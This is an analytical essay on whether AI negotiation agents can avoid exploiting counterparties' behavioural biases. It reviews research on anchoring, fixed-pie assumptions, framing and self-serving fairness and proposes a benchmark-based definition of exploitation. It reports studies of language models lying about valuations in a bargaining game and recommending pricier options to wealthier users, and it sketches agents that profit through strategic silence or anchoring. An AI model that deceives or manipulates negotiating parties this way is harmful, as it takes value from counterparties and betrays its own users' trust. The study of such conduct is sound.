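# Can AI negotiation agents avoid exploiting counterparties' behavioural biases?

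## How a negotiation creates and divides value, and the biases that distort it

In a negotiation, two or more parties who want partly different things try to agree on terms that each prefers to having no agreement. An AI negotiation agent is a computer program that bargains for a person or firm, or helps the people who bargain. Researchers have built such programs for decades, and companies now use them in ordinary trade. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart, the American retailer, has an AI system that negotiates replenishment terms with suppliers of frequently purchased, low-margin goods, and that no employee approves the result. Household bills are another use. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, a columnist had Meta's AI agent, Muse, look for a cheaper internet plan. Muse found one with the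 columnist's existing provider, then asked whether it should phone the provider's customer service line and ask for the retention team.

The supplier or household on the other side of such a negotiation will make mistakes, and half a century of experiments on human judgement suggests that many of these mistakes follow a pattern. A behavioural bias is a systematic departure from the choice that best fits a party's own preferences and information. A program that can predict the bias might use it to steer both sides towards a deal they would otherwise have missed, or to take money from whoever makes the mistake. The question is whether AI agents can produce more agreements and larger gains for both sides without profiting from the other side's predictable errors. Answering it requires measuring what a deal is worth to each party and separating the size of the gain from its division.

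### What a deal is worth

The principal is the person or firm an agent negotiates for, and the counterparty is the person, firm or AI agent on the other side. Each has an outside option, which is what that party gets if there is no agreement, known in the negotiation literature as the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). Suppose a supplier can sell a case of paper cups elsewhere for $8, and a retailer can buy one elsewhere for $11. Any price between $8 and $11 leaves both better off than no deal. At $9, the supplier gains $1 over its outside option and the retailer gains $2. These gains are their surpluses, and the sum, $3, is the joint surplus. A party's share is its percentage of the joint surplus, here 33% for the supplier and 67% for the retailer.

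A higher price would move money from the retailer to the supplier without changing the $3 joint surplus. Negotiation researchers call this claiming value. Creating value means increasing the joint surplus, which usually requires negotiating over more than one issue. For example, a delivery date that saves the supplier money and costs the retailer nothing increases the surplus whatever the price.

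If the two fail to agree, an outcome called an impasse, they lose the whole joint surplus. The agreement rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal, matters because counting only closed deals makes an agent's record look much better than it is. An agent that takes 70 per cent of the surplus in each deal but closes only 60 per cent of its negotiations collects, on average, 42 per cent of the available surplus, and its counterparty collects 18 per cent. An agent that splits the surplus evenly and closes 95 per cent of its negotiations collects 47.5 per cent, as does its counterparty.

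In the standard economic model of bargaining between perfectly rational parties, a buyer and a seller take turns proposing how to divide one dollar, and each round of delay shrinks the dollar by a factor δ, just below 1. A responder accepts any offer that is at least as good as waiting a round and then making the offer herself. If the proposer's share is *p*, the responder therefore needs 1 − *p* = δ*p*, so *p* = 1/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53 cents, and the split approaches half and half as δ approaches 1. The responder accepts the first offer, so the model has no bargaining and no impasse, as the economist David Autor points out in his lecture notes (Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Both are common in real negotiations. Autor suggests uncertainty, strategy, hostility and bias as possible explanations, so a lopsided or failed negotiation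 in an experiment may have a cause other than bias.

### Three apples and three oranges

*The Misrepresentation Game* (Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, 2016) shows with an example how two people can create value without producing anything. A man and a woman must divide a basket of three apples and three oranges. He values every fruit at $5. She values an apple at $10 and an orange at nothing. If they fail to agree, neither gets any fruit, so each person's payoff is also their surplus. The whole basket is worth $30 to each of them.

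Two people who know nothing of each other's tastes might split three apples and three oranges evenly, taking one and a half of each. His three fruits are worth $15 to him. Hers are also worth $15 to her, all from the apples, because she does not want the oranges. The joint surplus is $30. If they instead tell each other honestly what they like, they will see that he should get all the oranges and that only the apples are in dispute.

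| Apples to her | Her payoff | His payoff (the other apples and all the oranges) | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| 1 | $10 | $25 | $35 |
| 2 | $20 | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | $30 | $15 | $45 |

The equal honest split gives her two apples and him the rest. It is worth $20 to each of them, $5 more than cutting the basket in half. Gratch and colleagues assume that people want efficiency and fairness, and so treat this as the deal that typical human negotiators aim for. A deal is Pareto efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The fairness rule comes from the game theorist Ehud Kalai, and under it negotiators try to make the difference between their payoffs as small as possible.

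The last row has the largest joint surplus. The third apple is worth $10 to her and only $5 to him, so the total rises when she takes it. But his payoff falls to $15, which is what he would have had if they had split the basket in half. She can also reach this outcome by lying about her tastes. If they could exchange cash, he could sell her that apple for $7.50 and both would finish with $22.50. When they can trade only fruit, the deal with the largest total is not the one with the equal split. Joint surplus can therefore rise without both parties gaining, and an experimenter who recorded nothing else would rank the $30 and $15 outcome first.

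### Anchoring on the first offer

Anchoring is the influence of a first number on later judgements. *Winning a battle but losing the war* (2014) reports that this happens even when the number is completely arbitrary, and that researchers have replicated the effect in general-knowledge questions, property valuations and judicial verdicts. In a negotiation, the opening offer is the obvious candidate for an anchor.

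The classic test is in Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), *First offers as anchors*, which reports three experiments on bargaining between buyers and sellers. Whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better outcome, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. This advantage disappeared when Galinsky and Mussweiler directed the responder's attention to the opponent's alternatives to a deal in one experiment, and to the opponent's reservation price (the worst price the opponent would accept) in another. Thinking about the opponent's position changes neither the goods being traded nor anyone's outside option, so if it changes the price, the unequal split was at least partly due to a bias. These experiments come closer than most bargaining experiments to demonstrating exploitation, because the attentive responders give some idea of the deal that an unanchored counterparty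 would have reached. However, an opener can profit from anchoring without intending to.

One explanation for the pull of a first number is that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop as soon as they reach a value that seems plausible. Another is selective accessibility, where a number brings to mind whatever would justify it. Galinsky gives two examples in HBS Working Knowledge's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*. A high list price drew estate agents' attention to a house's spacious rooms or new roof and away from its small yard. Mechanics who started from a low figure for a car thought more about its faults, such as a failing clutch, than about how little it had been driven.

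*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It reports effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages in units of the standard deviation; by the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Making the first offer improved outcomes by 0.42. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, making an ambitious first offer rather than a moderate one improved them by 1.14. According to *The start of the deal*, published by the business school IMD, this means that first movers come out ahead in roughly 60 per cent of negotiations, compared with 50 per cent by chance, and that ambitious offers beat moderate ones about 75 per cent of the time.

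Petrowsky and colleagues found that ambitious first offers led to fewer deals (*g* = −0.42, based on only 13 effects) and left recipients less satisfied (−0.40). Earlier studies often dropped impasses from the analysis, which makes ambitious offers look better for the reason given above. The same team ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 participants to find out what drives recipients' reactions. Selective accessibility explained why first offers pulled counteroffers towards them, and anger explained the impasses. First offers also mattered less as the number of issues grew, so one should not apply the figure for haggling over a single price to a supply contract with a dozen clauses.

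Anchoring thus mainly affects how the surplus is divided. In a negotiation over price alone, it cannot change the joint surplus of a deal, but an anchor extreme enough to offend lowers the agreement rate, and both sides lose when there is no deal. Bias does not account for all of the 0.42. A recipient may infer, perhaps correctly, that a confident opener has good alternatives. The rational model above also gives the first mover a few cents more than half, for reasons unrelated to psychology. Going first can also backfire, as when a seller opens below what the buyer was about to offer and so anchors the price too low.

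### The fixed-pie bias

In the fruit basket example, he may well start by believing that she values fruit the way he does. Gratch and colleagues point out that he then sees a pie worth $30 and thinks $15 is a fair outcome, when the honest equal split would have paid him $20. The fixed-pie bias is the assumption that the other side's interests are wholly opposed to one's own.

Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie documented the fixed-sum assumption, the mistaken belief that whatever one side wins the other must lose, in two papers in 1990. *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* measured what negotiators believed about the other side through numerical estimates, rating scales and comments made while thinking aloud. By all three measures, people entered the negotiation with the assumption. Many then dropped it as they talked and discovered where both sides could gain. Those who missed or underestimated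 the room for joint gain made lower profits, both jointly and individually. Thompson and Hastie traced the difference to the first minutes of the negotiation. After five minutes, participants' comments showed six differences in how the still-biased and the accurate negotiators perceived the situation. A novice's initial belief therefore seems to matter less than how soon she discovers that it is wrong.

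Their other paper, *Social perception in negotiation* (1990), separates two mistakes that are easy to confuse. In a fixed-sum error, a negotiator assumes that the counterparty ranks the issues as she does, and so fails to trade what matters little to her for what matters a lot. The man who halves the oranges makes this error. In an incompatibility error, she fails to see that they both want exactly the same thing on some issue. An employer and a recruit who prefer the same office may each assume a conflict and compromise on an office that neither wanted. Thompson and Hastie found that a substantial number of negotiators overlooked completely compatible interests and settled for worse deals because of it. Negotiators prone to one error were not especially prone to the other. Those who learned the other party's interests early earned more than those who learned them late.

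The loss here is in the joint surplus. The two parties still reach agreement, and each may be content with half, but the total they divide is smaller than it had to be. These experiments therefore show waste rather than exploitation, since both parties hold the same false belief and neither takes advantage of the other's. Exploitation becomes possible when one party sees the spare value first, because that party can decide whether to mention it.

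The fixed-pie bias can also weaken for reasons other than the learning that Thompson and Hastie observed. *Multiparty Negotiations and the Fixed Pie Perception* (Montgomery, 2020) describes a study in which groups of more than two negotiators did just as well as pairs at finding effective agreements, despite facing a harder problem. Laurie Weingart of Carnegie Mellon University says this is because a multiparty setting breaks the fixed-pie assumption and leads people to cooperate more. Any arrangement that makes people ask what the others want might have much the same effect, though the study doesn't establish that.

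### Loss framing

Suppose the retailer paid the supplier of paper cups $10 a case last year and now offers $9. The supplier can accept, or hold out with an even chance of getting $10 or ending up with the outside option at $8. Both choices yield $9 on average. If the supplier measures from the outside option, the choice is between a sure gain of $1 and an even chance of gaining $2 or nothing, and most people in that position take the sure gain. If the supplier measures from last year's price, the same prices become a choice between a sure loss of $1 and an even chance of losing $2 or nothing, and most people gamble, which in a negotiation means refusing to concede. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this pattern in prospect theory, their account of how people choose under risk.

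Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman tested the effect of framing in 1985 in a simulated contract negotiation between a union and management. They gave participants the same bargaining problem but described its outcomes to some as gains and to others as losses. Negotiators who saw gains made more concessions than those who saw losses. Later experiments by several groups had similar results. Professional experience does not seem to remove the effect. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) cites work by Neale and Gregory Northcraft in which professional negotiators also behaved differently when only the framing of a problem changed.

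If both parties see their concessions as losses, they will hold out more often, and some will hold out too long, which lowers the agreement rate. If only one side sees losses, it concedes less than the side that sees gains, and should end up with more of the surplus when there is a deal. In an experiment the experimenter assigns the frame, so the result shows that wording can move a settlement but leaves open whether negotiators use it against each other. Negotiators can choose frames too, however. A retailer's agent does so if it draws the supplier's attention to the $8 and never mentions the $10, even if everything it writes is true.

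### Self-serving judgements of fairness

People who want a fair deal can still fail to reach one if they disagree about what is fair. In Thompson and Loewenstein's (1992) *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, participants bargained under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money until they settled. Negotiators' judgements of a fair outcome favoured their own side, and strikes lasted longer when these judgements were further apart.

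That left the cause unclear, because stubborn people might both claim more and settle less. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues answered the question in 1995 with a mock lawsuit, and Autor describes the design in full. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and knew they were reading the same pages. Each predicted what the judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement a neutral person would think fair. They then had 30 minutes to settle. Some participants learned whether they were plaintiff or defendant before reading the file, and others only afterwards, just before bargaining. People who don't yet know their role cannot slant their reading in its favour, so a difference in settlement between the groups must come from that slant rather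 than from personality. In this series of experiments, plaintiffs predicted awards almost twice as high as defendants did, and pairs who learned their roles first settled less often.

Babcock and colleagues then tested whether they could remove the bias, using the same case with 98 business students in 49 pairs. After the participants had read the file, the researchers used a short note to tell those in 23 pairs that disputants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list those weaknesses. In the 26 control pairs, the plaintiff's prediction of the award exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 35 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. In the pairs that made the list, the average gap was $4,676, and only one pair (4 per cent) failed to settle.

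In the game, the two sides submitted sealed bids every five minutes. If the bids overlapped, they settled at the midpoint; if not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees. A pair that never settled paid $50,000 in fees, and the judge then imposed an award of $30,560. A settlement only moves money from defendant to plaintiff, so the joint surplus from settling is the legal fees the pair avoids. That surplus was $50,000 at the start and fell by $10,000 after each failed round. Control pairs spent an average of $27,308 on fees and kept about 45 per cent of the initial surplus. Pairs that had listed their weaknesses spent an average of $13,478 and kept about 73 per cent.

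The same arithmetic explains why disagreement over the likely award can prevent a settlement. Before the first bid, any settlement between $5,560 and $55,560 would have left both sides better off than paying full fees and receiving the judge's ruling, but neither side knew the ruling, so they had to rely on their predictions. A plaintiff who expects $40,000 more than the defendant does will reject offers that the defendant considers generous, and a settlement that both would accept exists only while the fees they can still save exceed $40,000. After one failed round, the remaining savings exceed that amount barely or not at all. The average gap between predictions was $41,800 among pairs who never settled and $6,562 among those who did.

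In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their roles before reading again settled less often, and the way they weighed the legal arguments in their own favour fully accounted for the difference. But the effect was so much smaller than the original that a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, gave most weight to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless judge the replication a success because the results run in the original direction. The replication therefore supports the direction of the original effect more than its size. They did not repeat the experiment with the list of weaknesses, so the fall from 35 to 4 per cent still rests on 49 pairs of students who, as Babcock and colleagues concede, may have taken a hint about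 what the experimenters wanted.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that self-serving bias contributes to impasse. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review a field study in which Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards named the neighbouring districts they considered comparable for setting pay. Each side chose districts that favoured its own position, and this bias was correlated with impasse. Autor notes that answers to such a survey may be strategic, that some other factor may drive both the lists and the strikes, and that nothing was randomly assigned.

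Of the four biases, this one most directly lowers the agreement rate, and the delay it causes also reduces the joint surplus of the deals that are reached. It does not clearly favour either side. Both litigants overrate their case and both pay lawyers, so an impasse of this kind is not evidence that one party exploited the other. In earlier work, Babcock and Loewenstein told disputants about the bias, but it made no difference; people expected their opponents to show it and thought themselves immune. Listing the weaknesses of one's own case did help, at least in this experiment, which suggests that warning people about a bias does little to protect them, and that changing what they have to do before they bargain might work better.

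### Delegates, advisers and mediators

An AI system can enter a negotiation in one of three roles, and the role determines whose biases it must handle. One role is the delegate, which negotiates for a principal. Walmart's system is a delegate, as is the software that the chip maker Advanced Micro Devices uses to mark up non-disclosure agreements. Revilla and Saenz call these uses fully autonomous, though the systems work within limits that people set. They also describe a halfway stage, in which the software may accept pre-approved clauses or move a price within a given range but leaves critical decisions to people. At the shipping company Maersk, for example, a human expert approves the final agreement.

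A delegate meets the counterparty's biases directly and, if it runs on a language model, may bring some of its own. How it responds to them depends on what its designers reward. *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?*, a review of programs that researchers had tested against people, defines a proficient negotiator as one that achieves the best possible agreement for itself. A principal would naturally want this, but the definition rates an agent that created value, as in the oranges example, no higher than one that opened with an outrageous number, provided both gain the same amount. The review mentions other measures, including the combined payoff of both parties and the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, but does not identify a best one. None of these measures distinguishes value the agent created from gains it made through the other side's mistakes.

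An adviser suggests moves to a principal, who decides. At the stage that Revilla and Saenz call assisted, software from the company Luminance alerts a utility company to contracts that are due for early renewal at a discount, drafts the new contract, and may prepare the email, but does not send it. An adviser first has to deal with its own principal's biases. It could ask a plaintiff to write down the weaknesses of her case before she names a figure, much as Babcock and colleagues did on paper, or remind a buyer who has just heard a high price to think about the seller's alternatives. It could equally coach the plaintiff to open high so that her figure anchors the other side. In practice, an adviser can easily become a delegate. Muse was advising the columnist when it found the cheaper internet plan, and one message later it offered to make the call itself, which would have made it a delegate.

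A mediator is a neutral third party that helps both sides. Gratch and colleagues list mediation among the possible uses of agents that understand how people negotiate, and the fruit basket shows how such an agent could help. He and she each tell the mediator in confidence what they like, so neither has to worry that the other will use the information. The fixed-pie bias does no damage, because the mediator knows both sets of preferences and can propose giving him the oranges without guessing. But neutrality doesn't determine how to divide the apples. A mediator that aims for an equal split will suggest two apples for her, which leaves him with $20. One that aims for the largest joint surplus will suggest all three for her, which leaves him with $15.

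## What counts as exploiting a bias

Suppose the retailer's agent buys the paper cups at $8.90 a case. With the outside options still at $8 and $11, the supplier keeps $0.90 of the $3 joint surplus, or 30 per cent. The agent may have exploited a bias. It may also have bargained hard, known something about the market that the supplier did not, or met a supplier who wanted a quick sale. Any of these could lead to the same price, so to tell whether the agent exploited a bias, we also need to know what price the two would have reached if the supplier had not been biased.

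### Gain, loss and cause

An agent exploits a counterparty's behavioural bias when three conditions hold: the agent's principal gains relative to the unbiased benchmark, the counterparty loses relative to it, and the agent's conduct works because of the bias. The unbiased benchmark is the deal the same agent would reach with a counterparty who has the same preferences, information and outside option but lacks the bias. This is a working definition for negotiation. Philosophers and lawyers define related ideas in ways that classify some cases differently.

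A single deal can turn out well by luck, so it makes sense to measure gain and loss by average surplus over many negotiations, counting each impasse as zero. Let *A* and *C* be the average surpluses of the agent's principal and the counterparty when the counterparty has the bias, and let *A*₀ and *C*₀ be the same averages when it does not. The gain condition is *A* > *A*₀, and the loss condition is *C* < *C*₀.

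One side can lose without the other gaining. When the man with the fruit basket cuts it in half, he and the woman both end up $5 short of the honest equal split. A bias can even benefit the person who has it. A plaintiff who overrates her case may hold out longer and, if the defendant gives in, settle for more than an unbiased plaintiff would.

The causal condition requires a second comparison, between different things the agent might do. The prices below are invented for illustration.

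| What the retailer's agent does | Price with a supplier prone to anchoring | Price with an otherwise identical supplier who is not |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the price emerge from discussion | $9.50 | $9.50 |
| Opens at $8 | $8.90 | $9.50 |
| Refuses to pay more than $9.20 | $9.20 | $9.20 |
| Invents a rival quote of $9 | $9.00 | $9.00 |

Opening at $8 lowers the price only if the supplier is prone to anchoring. All three conditions hold, and the exploitation is worth $0.60 a case. The refusal and the invented quote each lower the price equally for both suppliers, so neither works through the bias.

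Other benchmarks are possible. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, review several ways to decide whether an AI system has harmed someone. One counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. Removing the agent altogether from a negotiation leaves the supplier with its $8 outside option, so every deal above $8 looks harmless, including the one at $8.90. Another approach compares people with their own earlier state, but Carroll and colleagues object that people also change for good reasons. Removing only the bias avoids both problems, but it keeps the agent the same in both halves of the comparison. An agent that is harsh with everyone therefore has a harsh benchmark, and a deal can be free of exploitation in this sense and still be unfair.

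### Exploitation and manipulation

Most existing theory is about manipulation, a wider idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion, but agree on little else about it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat it as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines the online kind as covert influence that works by "targeting and exploiting" weaknesses in how people make decisions. Anchoring fits this description well because the supplier sees the $8 but does not notice how that figure affects its estimate.

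Their account does not require the person influenced to lose anything. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent fatality rate. A surgeon who picks the first wording for that reason may be manipulating a patient into a choice that benefits them. The surgeon has not exploited the patient in the sense defined above, because nobody has gained at the patient's expense.

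Robert Noggle's account is closer to the causal condition. In 1996 he described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. For example, beliefs should be true, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. An anchor distorts attention when it brings to mind only what would justify it. In 2025 Noggle broadened the account to define manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, including giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. The working definition also covers a negotiator who profits from a mistake the counterparty was already making, but Noggle's account, read strictly, does not.

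Carroll and colleagues find that definitions of manipulation by AI systems draw on four features: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The gain condition resembles the incentive feature, and the loss condition is a kind of harm. The working definition leaves out intent and covertness.

Intent is hard to establish in a machine. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Henry Ashton, modelled on criminal law, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to establish in a language model because its picture of the world is implicit and hard to inspect. Carroll and colleagues also warn that a definition without intent may include accidents, such as a harmful act that a system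 tries once while exploring. Averaging over many negotiations removes most of this problem, because pure accidents do not recur reliably. Michael Klenk has proposed a standard closer to negligence, under which manipulators influence others without caring whether their method shows those others any reason to act. A delegate that only maximises price would meet that standard, whether or not machines can have intentions.

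*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from the user. That definition suits an assistant that secretly promotes a sponsor's product, but in a price negotiation the supplier knows that the retailer's agent wants to pay less, and anchoring still works. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading proxy for manipulation, because people often notice guilt trips and still regard them as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably essential, because someone who knows about an influence and assents to it has been persuaded rather than manipulated. The disagreement is partly about what has to be hidden. A supplier who knows the agent's aim may still be unaware of the first number's effect, in which case it has not assented to that effect.

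### Hard bargaining, better information and lies

Several common causes of lopsided deals involve no bias. If the retailer could buy its cups elsewhere for $9.20 instead of $11, the joint surplus would shrink to $1.20, and an even split would put the price at $8.60. That is lower than the $8.90 that anchoring produced, but it results only from the retailer's better outside option. A threat to drop the supplier from every shop might also lower the price. Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of coercion as relying on the target to choose rationally among options that someone else has narrowed.

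Better information works in a similar way. Suppose the agent has worked out that a new factory will open next month and depress prices, and signs a year's contract before the supplier finds out. A supplier who reasoned flawlessly from the same incomplete information would also have signed, so the benchmark is no better for the supplier than the actual deal, and the agent has exploited ignorance rather than a bias. The case is different if the supplier has the relevant fact and neglects it. In Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments, recipients of first offers who thought about the other side's position resisted the anchor, which suggests that the other recipients were failing to use something they could have worked out.

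Lying can be mistaken for exploiting a bias because it also enriches one side at the other's expense. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six language models in settings that included a bargaining game. In the game, two copies of the same model divide 100 tokens. Each has a private valuation, and after three rounds of discussion each states a valuation, *s*. The first copy receives 100 × *s*₁/(*s*₁ + *s*₂) tokens. If both have a true valuation of 20 and state it honestly, they get 50 tokens each. If one states 60 and the other stays honest, the first gets 75. Zaman and colleagues count any stated valuation more than 10 per cent above the true one as manipulation. They found that the lie rate depended mainly on the penalty for lying.

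Under the formula, the liar gains just as much against a flawless reasoner who states an honest 20, so the game measures deception rather than the exploitation of biases. A model's lie rate is also an unreliable stand-in for other kinds of manipulation. When Zaman and colleagues ranked the models in five settings, the rankings had an average correlation of only 0.055. Deception and exploitation can overlap when a lie succeeds only because the listener has a particular bias, as with the fixed-pie lie, a false claim to share the counterparty's priorities.

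Whether an agent is exploiting a counterparty also depends on who is harmed. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, found that 8 of 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users when the requests were identical. Those users are the agent's own principals, so this may be disloyalty, but it is not exploitation of a counterparty.

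### Hard cases

An agent can exploit a bias without deceiving anyone. Suppose a supplier's agent opens at $10.90 and says nothing false. The offer is a proposal, so it can't be untrue, but part of its effect may still come from anchoring. For example, it might raise the final price by $0.60 with a typical buyer, but by $0.20 with a buyer who reasons perfectly and takes a confident opening as some evidence that the supplier has other customers. The benchmark already includes the $0.20, so the remaining $0.40 is exploitation.

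Silence is harder to classify. In the fruit basket example, suppose the woman can see that the man assumes she likes oranges as much as he does. She says, "I'll have the apples and you have the oranges." He counts three fruits each, thinks each side has received $15 worth, and agrees. He gets $15, but she gets $30 because she never wanted the oranges. A man without the fixed-pie bias would know no more about her tastes, but he would ask. If she answered honestly, they would reach the equal split at $20 each. Compared with that split, she has gained $10 and he has lost $5, and her proposal succeeded because of his mistaken assumption. She has exploited his bias by staying silent, even though the joint surplus is $45 instead of $40.

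The verdict could change if she would have refused to answer even when asked, because the benchmark would then be worse for him and less of her gain would come from his bias. It could also change if he had proposed the swap himself and she had merely said yes, since she would then have profited from his mistake while doing very little. Whether failing to correct someone counts as conduct is the least settled part of the definition. Software can at least be tested by its behaviour. Carroll and colleagues mention a definition of agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. If a program volunteers its priorities when this brings its principal a better trade, but withholds them when the counterparty's mistake is worth more, its silence is a response to the bias, and it is reasonable to hold that silence against it.

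A mediator can use a bias to help both sides. Suppose the supplier of cups has an offer of $9 but is inclined to hold out for last year's $10, with an even chance of ending up at $10 or $8. The mediator suggests measuring from the $9 already on the table. Holding out now looks like an even chance of gaining or losing $1, and most people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so the supplier accepts. If the alternative was an impasse, the supplier is $1 better off and the retailer $2. This is exploitation only if an unbiased supplier would have done better than $9. If it would have reached $9.50, the mediator's framing has moved $0.50 from the supplier to the retailer, and the retailer has gained from a bias without doing anything itself. A mediator paid for every settlement deserves particular attention because it gains from frames that produce deals, whether or not the deals are good.

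Many people would still object to the harmless version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few if any defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Massimo Renzo argues that even benevolent manipulation fails to treat people as free to choose whether and how to pursue their own ends. The mediator could meet this objection by telling both sides what it was doing, but the frame might then have less effect.

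Friendliness also wins concessions. Charm is the first item on the encyclopedia's list of manipulative tactics, yet the philosopher Shlomo Cohen points out that much of ordinary social life depends on this sort of influence, and he denies that it is even typically bad. Whether friendliness exploits a bias in a negotiation depends on why the other side concedes. A supplier may accept $0.20 less because it reasonably infers that a pleasant customer will pay on time and complain less. Or it may simply enjoy the conversation and think it worth $0.20, in which case the price reflects a preference. But if a program is warm to everyone, and the supplier concedes because it feels that it owes a favour to somebody who will remember it, the concession rests on an error. Without that error, the supplier would have kept the $0.20. An experiment that found only that friendly agents get better prices would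 not show which of these explanations was correct.

The remaining case concerns people who insist on equal splits. Suppose a counterparty settles for 50 per cent of the surplus when it could have held out for 70. That choice alone doesn't show whether the agent exploited a bias. If the counterparty cares about equality, it got what it wanted, and an unbiased counterparty with the same preferences would also have settled for 50 per cent. If it mistakenly believed that it couldn't get more, the benchmark is higher and the agent may have exploited it.

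One way to find out is to ask the person affected. For recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how they would like to be influenced and, afterwards, whether they approve of the change. A negotiator could likewise learn what the alternative deal would have been and then say whether she would choose differently. People often defend what they have already done, so this method is imperfect, but it gives her some say in the judgement. Even a sincere taste for equality leaves room for exploitation if the agent controls what gets divided equally, as when the man accepted three oranges for three apples, thinking that he was getting an equal split.

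### Whether every first offer exploits

If even a truthful offer can exploit a bias, it may seem that no agent can avoid doing so. The argument goes like this:

1. In a negotiation over price, somebody has to name the first number.
2. The first number pulls the other side's judgement towards it, even if it carries no information.
3. No number is neutral, so the pull always favours one side.
4. An agent that gains from the pull exploits a bias.
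5. An agent that makes the first offer will therefore exploit a bias whenever the pull is in its favour, and no agent can open without pulling.

Waiting for the other side to open doesn't obviously help. People can anchor a negotiation against themselves, like the seller in the earlier example who opened too low, and an agent that stays quiet hoping for this is relying on their mistake.

Defenders of nudges, which are small changes in presentation that steer people without restricting their options, have used a similar argument to excuse deliberate framing. They say a doctor has to give either the survival rate or the fatality rate first, so choosing one on purpose cannot be manipulative. The encyclopedia counters with the example of a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into other passengers. That does not entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door as it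 closes. Likewise, even if some anchoring is inevitable, that doesn't make any particular use of it acceptable.

It is nearly true that somebody must name a first number, though the parties can discuss their priorities first or submit sealed bids simultaneously, as the litigants in Babcock and colleagues' experiment did. The claim that this number always pulls the recipient towards it is weaker, since recipients who think about the other side's position can resist it. The argument's main fault is to conclude that if the influence is unavoidable, profiting from it is too.

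A simple formula makes the difference visible. Let *B* be the benchmark price, *O* the opening offer and *w* the strength of the pull, between 0 and 1. Suppose the final price is

*P* = *B* + *w*(*O* − *B*).

With *B* at $9.50, *O* at $8 and *w* at 0.4, the price is $8.90, as in the table above. If the agent opens at $9.50 instead, the price is $9.50 however strong the pull is. This holds even though real anchoring may not be linear. Avoiding exploitation can therefore mean choosing an opening that gains nothing from the pull, even when the pull itself is unavoidable. The agent can also try to reduce *w*, for example by inviting the supplier to consider what the retailer would have to pay elsewhere. At *w* = 0, the opening no longer affects the price, so the agent doesn't have to know *B*.

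This reply is hard to apply because an agent that wants to open at *B* has to estimate it, usually without knowing the counterparty's outside option. In the formula, an error of $0.50 in the opening moves the final price by $0.20. If the errors cancel out, the agent does not profit on average, but some suppliers still lose. If the errors tend to favour its principal, the agent is again exploiting the bias, in a way that looks like honest miscalculation. An agent can realistically promise only a profit within a stated margin of zero, and checking that promise requires a way to measure the benchmark.

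Bargaining customs can also make it harder to settle at the benchmark. A supplier that expects customers to open low may respond to an offer of $9.50 by asking for $10.50, intending to settle at $10. To end up at the benchmark, the agent would have to open there and refuse to move. The definition permits this, because firmness works equally well on unbiased counterparties, but it may offend people who expect some give and take, and so lower the agreement rate. Restraint is still possible, but it also costs the principal $0.60 a case compared with what a less scrupulous agent would have obtained.

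If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, an agent that uses a bias to steer a supplier still manipulates it, even if the agent estimates the right price perfectly. Steering to the right price therefore answers the charge of exploitation but not the charge of manipulation. This is a reason to prefer methods that weaken the bias's effect over methods that only direct it toward the right price.

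### Where the law draws the line

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating the exploitation of biases as such. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. Nobody has to profit from it. The condition about the decision resembles the unbiased benchmark, because both compare what the person did with what they would have done otherwise.

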